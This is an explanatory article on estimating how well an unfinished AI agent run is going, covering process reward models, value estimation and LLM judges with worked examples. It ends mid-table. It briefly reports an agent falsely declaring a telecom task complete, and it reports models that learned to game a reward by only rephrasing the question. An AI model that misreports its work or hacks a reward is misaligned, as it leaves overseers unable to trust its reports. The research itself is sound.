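# Judging the partial progress of AI agents without ground truth

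## What does it mean to judge an unfinished task?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading what they return. A coding agent opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads the error messages. A customer-service agent looks up an order, talks to the customer and issues a refund. Judging an agent's partial progress means estimating how well the task is going before it ends. People want this estimate because a failing task can use up hours of computing time before anyone finds out, and because some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, cannot be undone.

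A run, or trajectory, is the full record of observations, reasoning, actions and tool results from one attempt at a task. A prefix is the part of a run that exists when the judging happens. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. In practice, the policy is the model with its settings and the software around it, which engineers call a harness. Models choose partly at random, so the same policy may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

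An outcome score rates only the finished result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For coding agents, the outcome score usually comes from a test suite, and a bug fix passes if the failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks. A progress score is any number that rates how well an unfinished run, or one of its steps, is going. This is more ambiguous than whether the finished result worked.

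### Four meanings of progress

Progress can mean how much of the work the agent has done. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a method for testing agents in conversation with users, defines it as the proportion of a task's subgoals that the agent has achieved.

Judging an unfinished task can also mean checking whether the latest step was correct. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), human experts labeled 8,509 steps taken by tool-using agents. They gave a step +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was reasonable but changed little, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful.

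Other researchers mean the chance of eventual success. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write it as

q_t = P^π(Y = 1 | h_t),

where h_t is the prefix up to step t, Y is 1 if the task ends in success and 0 if it does not, and π is the policy. To measure q_t one would copy the agent's situation at step t, let the same policy finish the job many times, and count the successes. The policy is part of the definition. A stronger agent that picked up the same half-finished work would have a better chance. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, calls this quantity a value function.

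Finally, progress can mean the change in that chance. The technical name is advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the chance of success in situation s, averaged over the actions the policy might take next, and Q(s, a) is the chance of success once it has taken action a. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive when the action gives a better chance of success than the policy's average. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "progress" only for this change and calls the chance itself "promise".

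An invented example shows how much the four can differ. An online shop charges tax on the full price when a customer uses a discount code, and an agent has to fix the bug, which is in the module that calculates tax. The task has four milestones: reproduce the error in a script, write a patch, see the script pass, and pass the project's hidden tests. The agent instead patches the module that prints invoices. The script passes because it reads the printed total, which now looks right, but the shop still charges the wrong amount.

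| Event | Milestones reached | Step taken by itself | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 of 4 | – | 0.50 | – |
| Reproduces the error in a script | 1 of 4 | correct | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Patches the invoice module | 2 of 4 | wrong | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Runs the script, which passes | 3 of 4 | correct | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Each chance is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued 20 times from that point. It would succeed 10 times from the start but only twice from the last row. By then the agent has done three quarters of the work, and its latest step is valid because running the script was sensible and the agent read the result accurately. Success is still unlikely, and the last step even lowered the odds a little, because a passing script makes the agent less likely to look elsewhere.

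Whether that last step counts as correct depends on the labelling rule. Fan and colleagues mark every step that depends on an earlier mistake as −1 until the agent corrects it, so their annotators would probably reject the script run marked correct in the table. Even under this strict rule, Fan and colleagues report that 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls, and 47.3% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The share was only about a quarter on their two question-answering benchmarks, so how much one can infer about a run from a valid step varies with the kind of task.

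The measures can also differ in the agent's favour. Xi and colleagues give the case of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then presses "back". The click was a poor step, but it barely set the agent back. An agent that has to log in before it can post a comment must first leave the page where the comment belongs. If progress is measured by distance from that page, leaving it counts as a loss, but the task cannot succeed without that step.

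Published work does not separate these meanings consistently. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score the intermediate steps of a run. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for models of step correctness but notes that other papers use it for models of eventual success. The two meanings can lead to different labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions to mathematics problems using two methods. One method continued each solution from every step and checked whether any continuation reached the right answer. The other asked a language model whether each step was correct. The methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the data. Some of the disagreement is labelling noise, but some occurs because the methods measure different things, since a model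 can reach a right answer from a wrong step.

### What "without ground truth" means

Ground truth is an authoritative check of success, such as a hidden test suite, an answer key or the true state of a database. Judging without ground truth means judging when no such check is available. In the example, the hidden tests would expose the misplaced patch, but they run only after the agent submits its work. Many real tasks have no such tests.

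The agent's own script and statements are still available as evidence, but the script misleads here, and the statements may be no more reliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports a telecom support run in which the agent declared the task complete at a measured connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

Methods for judging unfinished tasks often use known outcomes to train the judge beforehand or to check its judgments afterwards. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a small model that predicts failure, on 7,636 steps from finished runs, each labelled with whether its run succeeded or failed. They then checked the critic's predictions against the outcomes of runs on tasks it had never seen. While a new run is under way, the critic has only the steps so far.

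A single outcome cannot show that a progress score was wrong as a forecast, because each run ends only once and a run with a 0.10 chance of success will sometimes succeed. According to *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), progress itself also has no objective ground truth in tasks that offer only an outcome score, so the accuracy of progress estimates cannot be measured directly. The study instead compares the average estimates for successful and failed runs. The share of work done is easier to verify afterwards. Wang and colleagues replay a conversation up to a chosen point in a fresh copy of the environment and read the true stage of the task from the environment's state.

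### Ranking, false alarms and calibration

Researchers describe the accuracy of a progress score mainly in three ways.

A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a monitor predicts failure for a run that would have succeeded. In a set of 100 runs, for example, 40 will fail and 60 will succeed. A monitor raises an alarm on 30 of the failing runs and 6 of the successful ones. It catches 75% of the failures, and its false-positive rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would lower both figures.

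AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a monitor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two failed runs receive risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs receive 0.5 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one failed and one successful run, three are in the right order and one is not (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair counts as half correct. Halving all four scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. AUROC does depend on which runs are compared. On a mixture of tasks, a monitor can do well just by recognising the hard ones, so some studies also compute a within-task AUROC from repeated runs of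 one task by one agent.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster that gives each of 20 runs a 0.7 chance of success is calibrated if 14 succeed. If only 7 succeed, it is badly overconfident, however well it ranks the runs. But Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a forecaster that always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated and useless. If 60 of 100 runs succeed, a forecaster that says 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

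### What people do with a progress score

Progress scores have four main uses, and each tolerates different errors. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the usual accuracy measures may not match how well a scoring model performs in practice.

The most direct use of a score is to decide whether to stop or correct a run midway, so the score has to be informative about that particular run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, point out that knowing which tasks are hard helps to allocate computing time but not to decide whether to abort the current attempt. False positives do harm here because they stop runs that would have succeeded. If 80 of 100 runs would succeed, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% that stops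 every run it flags would end four of those 80. Corrections can also do harm. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.94, yet letting it interrupt the agent cut one model's success rate by 26 percentage points, because the interruptions derailed runs that were going well. The score also needs to be calibrated when the rule for intervening uses a probability, such as "call a human if the chance of success falls below 0.2".

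Choosing between candidate runs is less demanding, because only their order matters. The common method, best-of-N, has the agent attempt the same task N times and keeps the attempt with the highest score, so scores that are all 0.3 too high do no harm. Choosing well is also a different skill from finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared a scorer trained on labels from continued solutions with one trained on human step labels. When each picked the best of eight answers, the first reached 65.9% accuracy and the second 64.9%. When they had to find the first wrong step, the first scored 40.1 and the second 56.5 on a 100-point scale that balances finding errors in flawed solutions against recognizing correct ones.

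In training, the score becomes a reward, and the agent learns to act in ways that raise it. An outcome score gives every action in a run the same credit, so a progress score is useful in training if it distinguishes useful actions from useless ones within a run. It also has to stay accurate on the new behaviour that training produces, which a fixed collection of old runs can't test. Otherwise, the agent may learn to raise the score in ways that do not serve the goal, which is called reward hacking.

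Reporting partial credit requires no forecast. To measure how much of a task an agent completed, an evaluator needs milestones that represent real parts of the work and a reliable count of those the agent reached. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* objects to pass-or-fail thresholds because they discard this information. With a threshold of 0.8, the bug-fixing agent that reached three of four milestones scores the same as an agent that did nothing. Its 0.75 is defensible as partial credit, but would be off by 0.65 as a forecast for the same run.

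### Judging online and judging in hindsight

A judge works online when it sees only the run so far, and in hindsight when it sees the whole run. Deciding whether to stop a run early requires online judgement, but choosing among finished candidates, training and assigning partial credit can be done after the run ends. The process reward model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) works online because it scores each step using only the text up to that step.

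*DENSE* (2026), a method that has a language model label every action of a completed run, explicitly distinguishes hindsight from ground truth. Later events may reveal that an earlier action was redundant or that the agent undid it, but they do not give the judge access to the external check of success. A judge could read the bug-fixing run to its last line and still mistakenly believe that the patch works.

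Hindsight does show a judge the consequences of an action. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied its effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. If the task is to put a heated mug on a table, for example, an agent standing at the table with a cold mug has to walk away to heat it. They took such moments from runs that later succeeded and asked a model named JEV whether the next action had helped. Its mean score was 0.41 when it saw only the prefix and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The scores of all five other models they tested also rose.

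The benefit of showing a judge the whole run depends on which meaning of progress it has to assess. In 462 ALFWorld runs, Liu and colleagues gave JEV the whole run and compared its scores for actions that completed a subgoal with its scores for actions that changed nothing. JEV scored the useful actions 0.36 higher when asked whether each action had helped, but the gap was only 0.05 when it was asked whether the task would succeed after each action. The small gap is to be expected, because once the outcome is given, the answer to "will it succeed?" is the same at every step, while the judge still has to work out how much each step contributed.

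Good results in hindsight are therefore weak evidence of good performance online. In *HINTBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice risky behaviour by agents, the best score was 80.34 out of 100 on complete runs and 64.43 on prefixes, where the top-scoring model leaned strongly towards calling a run safe. The two tests used different samples, so the size of the drop is approximate. An experiment that looks online can also depend on hindsight. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of research agents, reports how well various signals predict failure at 50% of a run. That is a fair way to chart when information arrives, but the halfway point is unknown until the run ends, so a live monitor would have to check after a set number of steps or amount of computing instead.

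## How can the chance of eventual success be estimated from an unfinished run?

An unfinished run has no outcome yet, so researchers have to estimate its chance of success using other runs. They usually collect those runs in advance, on tasks where they can check the result.

The estimate may be of the state value V, the action value Q or the advantage A = Q − V. Let r be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a policy π, the two values are:

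Q^π(s, a) = E[r | the agent takes action a in s, then follows π to the end]

V^π(s) = the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π might take in s

E stands for the expected value, which here is the probability of success. Suppose a coding agent will run the tests next with probability 0.75 and rewrite the file with probability 0.25. If it succeeds in 70% of runs after running the tests and in 30% after rewriting the file, V is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60. Running the tests has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10, and rewriting the file has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. An advantage therefore compares an action with the agent's average over its possible next actions, so even an agent that nearly always fails can take actions with a positive advantage.

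All three numbers depend on the policy that finishes the job. If a coding agent deletes a configuration file by mistake, a weak agent may never work out what went wrong, while a strong one restores the file from version control. A value estimate can therefore go out of date when a developer replaces the model. Extra attempts also strengthen a policy. If one attempt from a given state succeeds with probability p, then K independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 0.05 chance becomes 0.81 with 32 attempts.

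### Restarting the run and counting successes

The chances in the bug-fixing example come from Monte Carlo estimation, which means continuing the run many times from one point and counting the successes.

*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to label the steps of mathematics solutions, which others had paid human annotators to do. A model called the completer finished each partial solution eight times, and a program checked the final answers against the answer key. A step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does. The team trained its process reward model on hard labels, using about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 270,000 to competition problems from MATH.

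Hard labels based on four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with human labels on 86% of 160 hand-marked steps. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because a single lucky success gives a bad step a label of 1. A step with a 5% chance of leading to success gets that label 34% of the time with eight continuations and 96% of the time with 64. Soft labels instead moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations rose. Even so, models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

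Larger completers also produced better labels, and a completer that had not seen the test questions during training produced much worse ones. Improving the agent can make old labels less useful too. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used their reward model to choose among 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. This scored 37.3% on MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning had improved the 7-billion-parameter model, the majority vote scored higher, 42.3% to 41.1%. The researchers suspect that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

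Small samples are another source of error. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 of 8 continuations from just before a step and in 2 of 8 from just after it. The estimates are V = 0.625 and Q = 0.25, so the estimated advantage of the step is −0.375. A proportion p estimated from n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.171 before the step and 0.153 after it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.171² + 0.153²) = 0.230, and a rough 95% interval for the advantage runs from −0.82 to +0.08. The interval includes zero, so a step that seems very harmful may have done no harm. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take 169 continuations from each point. An error in one step's estimate affects the next step's estimate too, because the success rate measured after one step is also the rate measured before the next. If that rate is too low by chance, the first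 step looks worse than it was and the second looks better.

The method requires a lot of computation for long runs. For a 30-step run, a researcher needs eight continuations from the start and eight after every step except the last, or 240 in total. If each continuation also ends at step 30, those from the start take 30 steps, those after step 1 take 29, and so on. One continuation from each point takes 465 steps in total, and eight from each point take 3,720, or 124 times the length of the original run. With 169 continuations from each point, the total is 78,585 steps. The total grows roughly with the square of the run's length, so a 300-step run would need about 361,000 steps with eight continuations per point.

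*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) avoids most of this computation when the correct answer is a short piece of text. It measures how much a step raises a model's log-probability of the correct answer, then subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. The model only has to read the text, not finish the solution. This took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations and generated 98% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A reward model trained on the new labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of process reward models, against 38.8 for one trained on Monte Carlo labels. The method is hard to apply to agents because a successful flight booking, for example, is a change in an airline's database, not a string whose probability a model can calculate.

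### When the agent cannot go back

A mathematics solution is only text, so anyone can copy it and continue from any point, but an agent's situation also includes the world outside the model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that Monte Carlo estimation becomes infeasible for agents with long runs, because irreversible actions rule out backtracking and repeated trials. Engineers can often restore a coding agent's saved files or reset a simulated customer, but they can't undo a message the agent has sent to a real customer.

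Restoring the files may not be enough either, since other services and people keep changing, and the same search may return different results tomorrow. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, points out that agents usually face environments whose responses are unknown in advance and partly random.

Choudhury avoids restarting runs partway through by running the agent on each task several times from the beginning. A program records every pair of situation and action, and when several runs pass through the same pair, it averages their outcomes to get the pair's label. If four runs reach the same situation, take the same action and succeed three times, the label is 0.75. But a situation includes the whole history, so two runs stop sharing situations as soon as they differ, and Choudhury found far fewer situations with several visits than with one. When only one run visited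 a pair, the label is that run's outcome, as it would be for a classifier that predicts failure. The trained model then has to smooth out the noise by learning from similar histories.

This was enough to improve decisions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each turn, a 3-billion-parameter agent proposed 16 responses, and the reward model chose which one to use. This raised the original agent's success rate on unfamiliar tasks only from 64.9% to 67.9%. It raised the rate from 73.9% to 84.3% for the agent after one round of reinforcement learning, even though the reward model had learned from runs of the original agent. A value estimate can thus remain useful after a modest change in policy, although it no longer estimates exactly the right quantity.

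### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, needs no extra continuations. It relies on the fact that V already averages over everything that might happen next, so a correct estimate should equal the average of the estimates one step later. If a model estimates 0.6 before a step and 0.3 after it, the drop is evidence that 0.6 was too high. The method moves the earlier estimate part of the way towards the later one:

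V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)].

With a learning rate η of 0.1, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.57. At the end of the run, the actual outcome replaces the next estimate. Over many runs, information about success and failure spreads backwards from the last steps to the first. This method introduces bias because the model learns partly from its own estimates, which may be wrong. Monte Carlo estimates don't have this bias, but they are noisy and take more computation.

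Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tests both kinds of learning on ordinary reward models. Developers train these models to predict which of two finished responses people prefer, and use only the score at the last token. The scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the training:

Monte Carlo: (score after k tokens − final score)²

Temporal difference: (score after k tokens − score after k + 1 tokens)²

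Training holds the later score in each penalty fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. The best possible score for a partial response is then the expected final score, which makes the reward model a value function.

When a standard 32-billion-parameter reward model read only the first half of two responses, it picked the better one 60.1% of the time. With the penalties, that figure rose to 88.9%, and accuracy on full responses stayed about the same. In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score falls sharply at the mistake and partly recovers as the next numbers are right. Nikulkov also found that the scores only approximate true expected values, with smaller errors for longer prefixes. The tests used single responses with no tools, and the expected score still depends on which policy writes the rest.

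Xi and colleagues apply temporal-difference learning to agents with tools. Their method, AgentPRM, is separate from Choudhury's method of the same name. The agent attempts each training task 16 times from the start. The label for each step mixes the run's actual outcome with the model's current scores for that step and later ones. A setting called λ controls the mixture. If later rewards are not discounted, the outcome has weight λ^k when k steps remain.

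Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. One of their benchmarks, a simulated online shop called WebShop, allows at most six rounds, so the outcome makes up at least 77% of every label. In a 100-step run, it would make up less than 1% of the first label, and the rest would come from the model's guesses. Good results on short tasks are therefore limited evidence that the method works on long ones.

The training loss has one term for promise and one for progress. Write M_t for the model's score at step t and Q̂_t for the label. The loss for the step is

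½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]².

The promise term penalises errors in the chance of success, and the progress term, weighted by β, penalises errors in how much that chance changed. Xi and colleagues set β to 1. Suppose the labels for two consecutive steps are 0.6 and 0.3. Scores of 0.5 and 0.2 are each too low by 0.1, but the drop of 0.3 is correct, so the progress term is zero. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 are also each off by 0.1, but they drop by only 0.1, so the progress term adds 0.04 to the loss. The trained model still outputs only the promise. Treating the difference between consecutive scores as an advantage requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action always has the same result, and Xi and colleagues assume this.

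The model was tested on 90 to 100 tasks from each of WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft. In BabyAI an agent follows instructions in a grid world, and in TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items. The agent used beam search, which tries several actions from each of several partial runs and keeps the resulting runs with the highest scores. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent that kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions from each.

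| Scoring model | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only the outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Predicts the outcome from each step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gain is large on WebShop and TextCraft but negligible on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues report that AgentPRM needed about an eighth as much computing as the other scoring models, on average across the three tasks. AgentPRM's training labels require no restarts, but beam search needs an environment that can be copied, because the agent explores several versions of the run at once.

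On WebShop, beam search reached 76.0% with the model trained by temporal-difference learning and 70.5% with the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, which took 1.9 times as many tokens to collect. Part of this advantage may come from better labels rather than from temporal-difference learning. Xi and colleagues used hard Monte Carlo labels, which mark a step as 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeds, so a step with a 10% chance of success gets a label of 1 in 81% of cases.

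A later test by another group found a much smaller benefit. Oh and colleagues trained an AgentPRM for WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model and used it to choose one of eight finished runs for each of 100 tasks. The chosen runs succeeded on 33% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% across all eight runs. At least one of the eight runs succeeded on 45% of tasks, so perfect choices would have reached 45%.

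### Rewarding the change under another policy

A high chance of success may come from good work earlier in the run rather than from the latest step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a beam search that holds two partial solutions to a mathematics problem. A further step lowers the stronger solution's chance of success by 0.05, while a step from the weaker one raises its chance by 0.20. If the chances were 0.60 and 0.30 beforehand, they are now 0.55 and 0.50. A search that ranks solutions by their chance of success alone keeps the one that just got worse, and drops the one that is improving if it lacks room for both.

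Setlur and colleagues therefore score each step by

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a).

Here π is the base policy, which writes the solution, and α sets the weight of the advantage. The new element is μ, the "prover", a different policy that tries to finish the solution from before and after each step. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict the prover's advantage. Rewarding the difference between two states is related to potential-based shaping, an older method of adding rewards in reinforcement learning.

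Using the base policy as its own prover would add nothing in reinforcement learning. Standard training on outcomes already increases the probability of actions with a positive advantage and reduces it for the rest, so an extra reward equal to the same advantage leaves the direction of learning unchanged. A weak base policy also fails from almost every state, so nearly all its advantages are close to zero.

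A very strong prover succeeds from almost any starting point, so its advantages are also close to zero. If the base policy merely restates the question, a strong prover can still solve the problem, so the useless step isn't penalized. Rewarding the prover's chance of success itself, instead of the change in that chance, is worse because the restatement then gets a high reward. Setlur and colleagues found in their experiments that this reward led models to do nothing but rephrase the question.

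A useful prover lies somewhere between these extremes, depending on the base policy. Setlur and colleagues build provers by letting the base policy make K attempts and keeping the best. If this selects a correct attempt whenever there is one, the prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the base policy's chance of success on a single attempt. The table uses invented chances to show how clearly such a prover separates a good step from a poor one.

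| Prover | Gap when the base policy's chances are 0.20 and 0.05 | Gap when they are 0.50 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, 1 attempt | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Best of 32 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Four attempts make the difference between the two steps much clearer for a weak policy but slightly less clear for a strong one. With 32 attempts, the strong policy succeeds after either step, so the difference disappears.

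A large gap is not enough, because the prover might give high scores to steps that the base policy cannot use. For example, a substitution may help a strong mathematician but leave a weaker one stuck. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the guaranteed improvement grows with the variation in the prover's advantages across the base policy's actions. The guaranteed improvement shrinks when the prover's ranking of those actions conflicts with the base policy's. The result does not require the prover to be stronger than the base policy.

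Experiments on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters fit the theory. For the smallest model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the largest, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the largest model itself. Beam search with process advantage verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome scorer, and it used compute 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In reinforcement learning, models trained with the added reward reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples.

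These gains come from mathematics, where a prover can take over at any line. For an agent, the prover would need a copy of the environment both before and after each step. Using a prover also adds to the computation needed for labelling. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the method with eight continuations by the base model and four by a small prover, it generated 2.38 times as many tokens as Monte Carlo labelling alone.

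### Comparing a trained model with its reference

Oh and colleagues propose an estimate called progress advantage, which needs no continuations, step labels or separate reward model. It compares a language model after reinforcement learning with a reference version of the same model from before that training. They reason that if training made an action more likely, the action probably tends to lead to reward.

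The derivation starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the reference. Write π_ref for the reference policy and β for the strength of the penalty (not the β in AgentPRM's loss). Let Q_β(s, a) be the expected future reward after action a, minus the penalties for later actions. In each situation, the best policy chooses its probabilities π(a|s) to maximise

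Σ_a π(a|s) [Q_β(s, a) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))].

The probabilities must add up to 1. Solving the problem under that condition gives the trained policy

π_RL(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_β(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log(π_RL(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q_β(s, a) − β log Z(s).

Substituting this result into the expression that the policy maximises gives a maximum of β log Z(s). This maximum is the state value V_β(s), so the right-hand side is the advantage Q_β(s, a) − V_β(s). Anyone with both models can compute the left-hand side, up to the constant β, from the probabilities the models assign to an action.

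Suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, β is 0.5, and the actions have values of 1 and 0. Then Z is 4.19, and the trained policy chooses the better action with probability 0.88. The log-ratio for that action, scaled by β, is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5) = 0.28. The state value is 0.5 × log(4.19) = 0.72, so the action's value minus the state value is also 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

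Progress advantage differs from the advantage defined earlier. In the example, the trained policy's average reward is 0.88, so the better action has an advantage of only 0.12 by the earlier definition. The two differ because V_β subtracts the penalty for departing from the reference. Progress advantage can still rank actions correctly within one situation, but its value is not a change in the probability of success.

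The derivation still holds when the environment is random. Earlier work used the same log-ratio to recover the reward for each token of a text, which works when the next state is the old text plus one token. When a tool or a customer replies unpredictably, that calculation includes terms that can't be computed from the two models. Calculating the advantage avoids these terms because Q_β already averages over the possible replies.

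The stronger assumptions concern the models. The trained model has to be the best possible policy for its training objective, and Oh and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly test this. The method also requires the actual reference model. Companies rarely publish intermediate versions, so in most cases Oh and colleagues use the publicly released base model instead. Many training algorithms have no explicit penalty and only limit how far each update can move the model. Oh and colleagues prove that if such a limit holds relative to the reference, the trained model stays close to it, but this is weaker than proving that the model has the exponential form the derivation requires. Finally, the reward in the formula is the one the developer used in training, which may have little to do with the user's current task.

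The choice of reference can matter a great deal. In a controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzle game Sokoban themselves, so they knew the true reference. For each of 64 new starting positions, they generated 128 attempts and used progress advantage to choose one. With the true reference, it chose a successful attempt every time. With the public base model as a substitute, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. But in FrozenLake, a game in which the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, the true reference was no better than the substitute. Both helped, but they fell far short of a perfect selector.

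On more realistic tasks, Oh and colleagues used progress advantage to choose one of eight finished runs. They tested two agents on four benchmarks covering tool calls, online shopping, office work and airline customer service. The table gives average success rates.

| Agent | Average of the 8 runs | Chosen by progress advantage | At least 1 of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 33.1% | 38.8% | 45.4% |
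| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 62.1% | 67.5% |

The best competing scoring method averaged 33.6% for Gemma and 55.8% for Qwen. Most of the gain came from the shopping and airline service tests. On the tool-call and office-work tests, choosing among eight runs never beat a single run in which the agent always took its most probable next token.

The numbers are also somewhat inflated. Progress advantage scores each token, and Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining these scores into one for the whole run, then reported the best result for each agent and benchmark. With the same combination used throughout, progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods, but by a smaller margin.

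The calculation uses only the text so far, so it also works on an unfinished run. How early it becomes informative varies. In airline customer service, the average step scores of successful and failed runs differed from the beginning. In retail customer service, they were nearly the same until close to the end, so a monitor would have had little warning of failure.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the lowest-scoring step is the one that caused a failure. They used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which annotators had marked the earliest decisive error. On runs from hand-designed teams, progress advantage was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures, though the task was hard for both. GPT-4o produced these runs, but smaller open models scored them. According to the derivation, a score reflects how good a step would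 be if the scoring model finished the task, which may differ from how good it was for GPT-4o.

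## Can a language model tell a useful step from a useless one?

Most of the estimates described so far need many extra runs, a purpose-built model or access to a model's internal probabilities. An LLM judge needs none of these. It is a general language model prompted to read a run and rate the steps, so anyone who can call a capable model can use one. The drawback is that its ratings are based on its reading of the text, not on sampled outcomes.

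### Setting up a judge

In AgentProcessBench, the judge receives the user's request, the definitions of the agent's tools and the complete run. Fan and colleagues ask it to reason about each of the agent's steps in turn, score each one +1, 0 or −1, and then say whether the whole task succeeded. Much of the prompt consists of rules for scoring awkward cases. A web request that times out usually gets a 0 if trying it was sensible, and repeating a failed action without changing anything usually gets a −1.

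*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) sends the judge a separate request for each step. The judge sees only the information the agent had at that moment and the action the agent then took, and reports whether the step contains an error. There is no neutral label, and under the prompt an unnecessary step counts as an error. A harmless extra lookup could therefore get a 0 from one judge and an error flag from the other, even if both understood the run equally well.

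The questions can also be more specific. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer. For each step, its judge identifies the subgoal the agent was working on and assesses whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it.

### Combining step scores into a run score

Choosing between runs requires one number per run. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the sum and the mean of the step scores as the usual rules. Other rules use the lowest step score or how far the agent got before its first error. These rules can rank the same runs differently even when every step label is right, as four invented runs show.

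| Run | Step labels | Sum | Mean | Minimum | First error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 +1 −1 | 1 | 0.33 | −1 | step 3 | fails |
| B | +1 +1 −1 +1 +1 +1 0 +1 +1 +1 | 7 | 0.70 | −1 | step 3 | succeeds |
| C | +1 +1 +1 +1 | 4 | 1.00 | +1 | none | succeeds |
| D | +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 | 4 | 0.50 | −1 | step 7 | fails |

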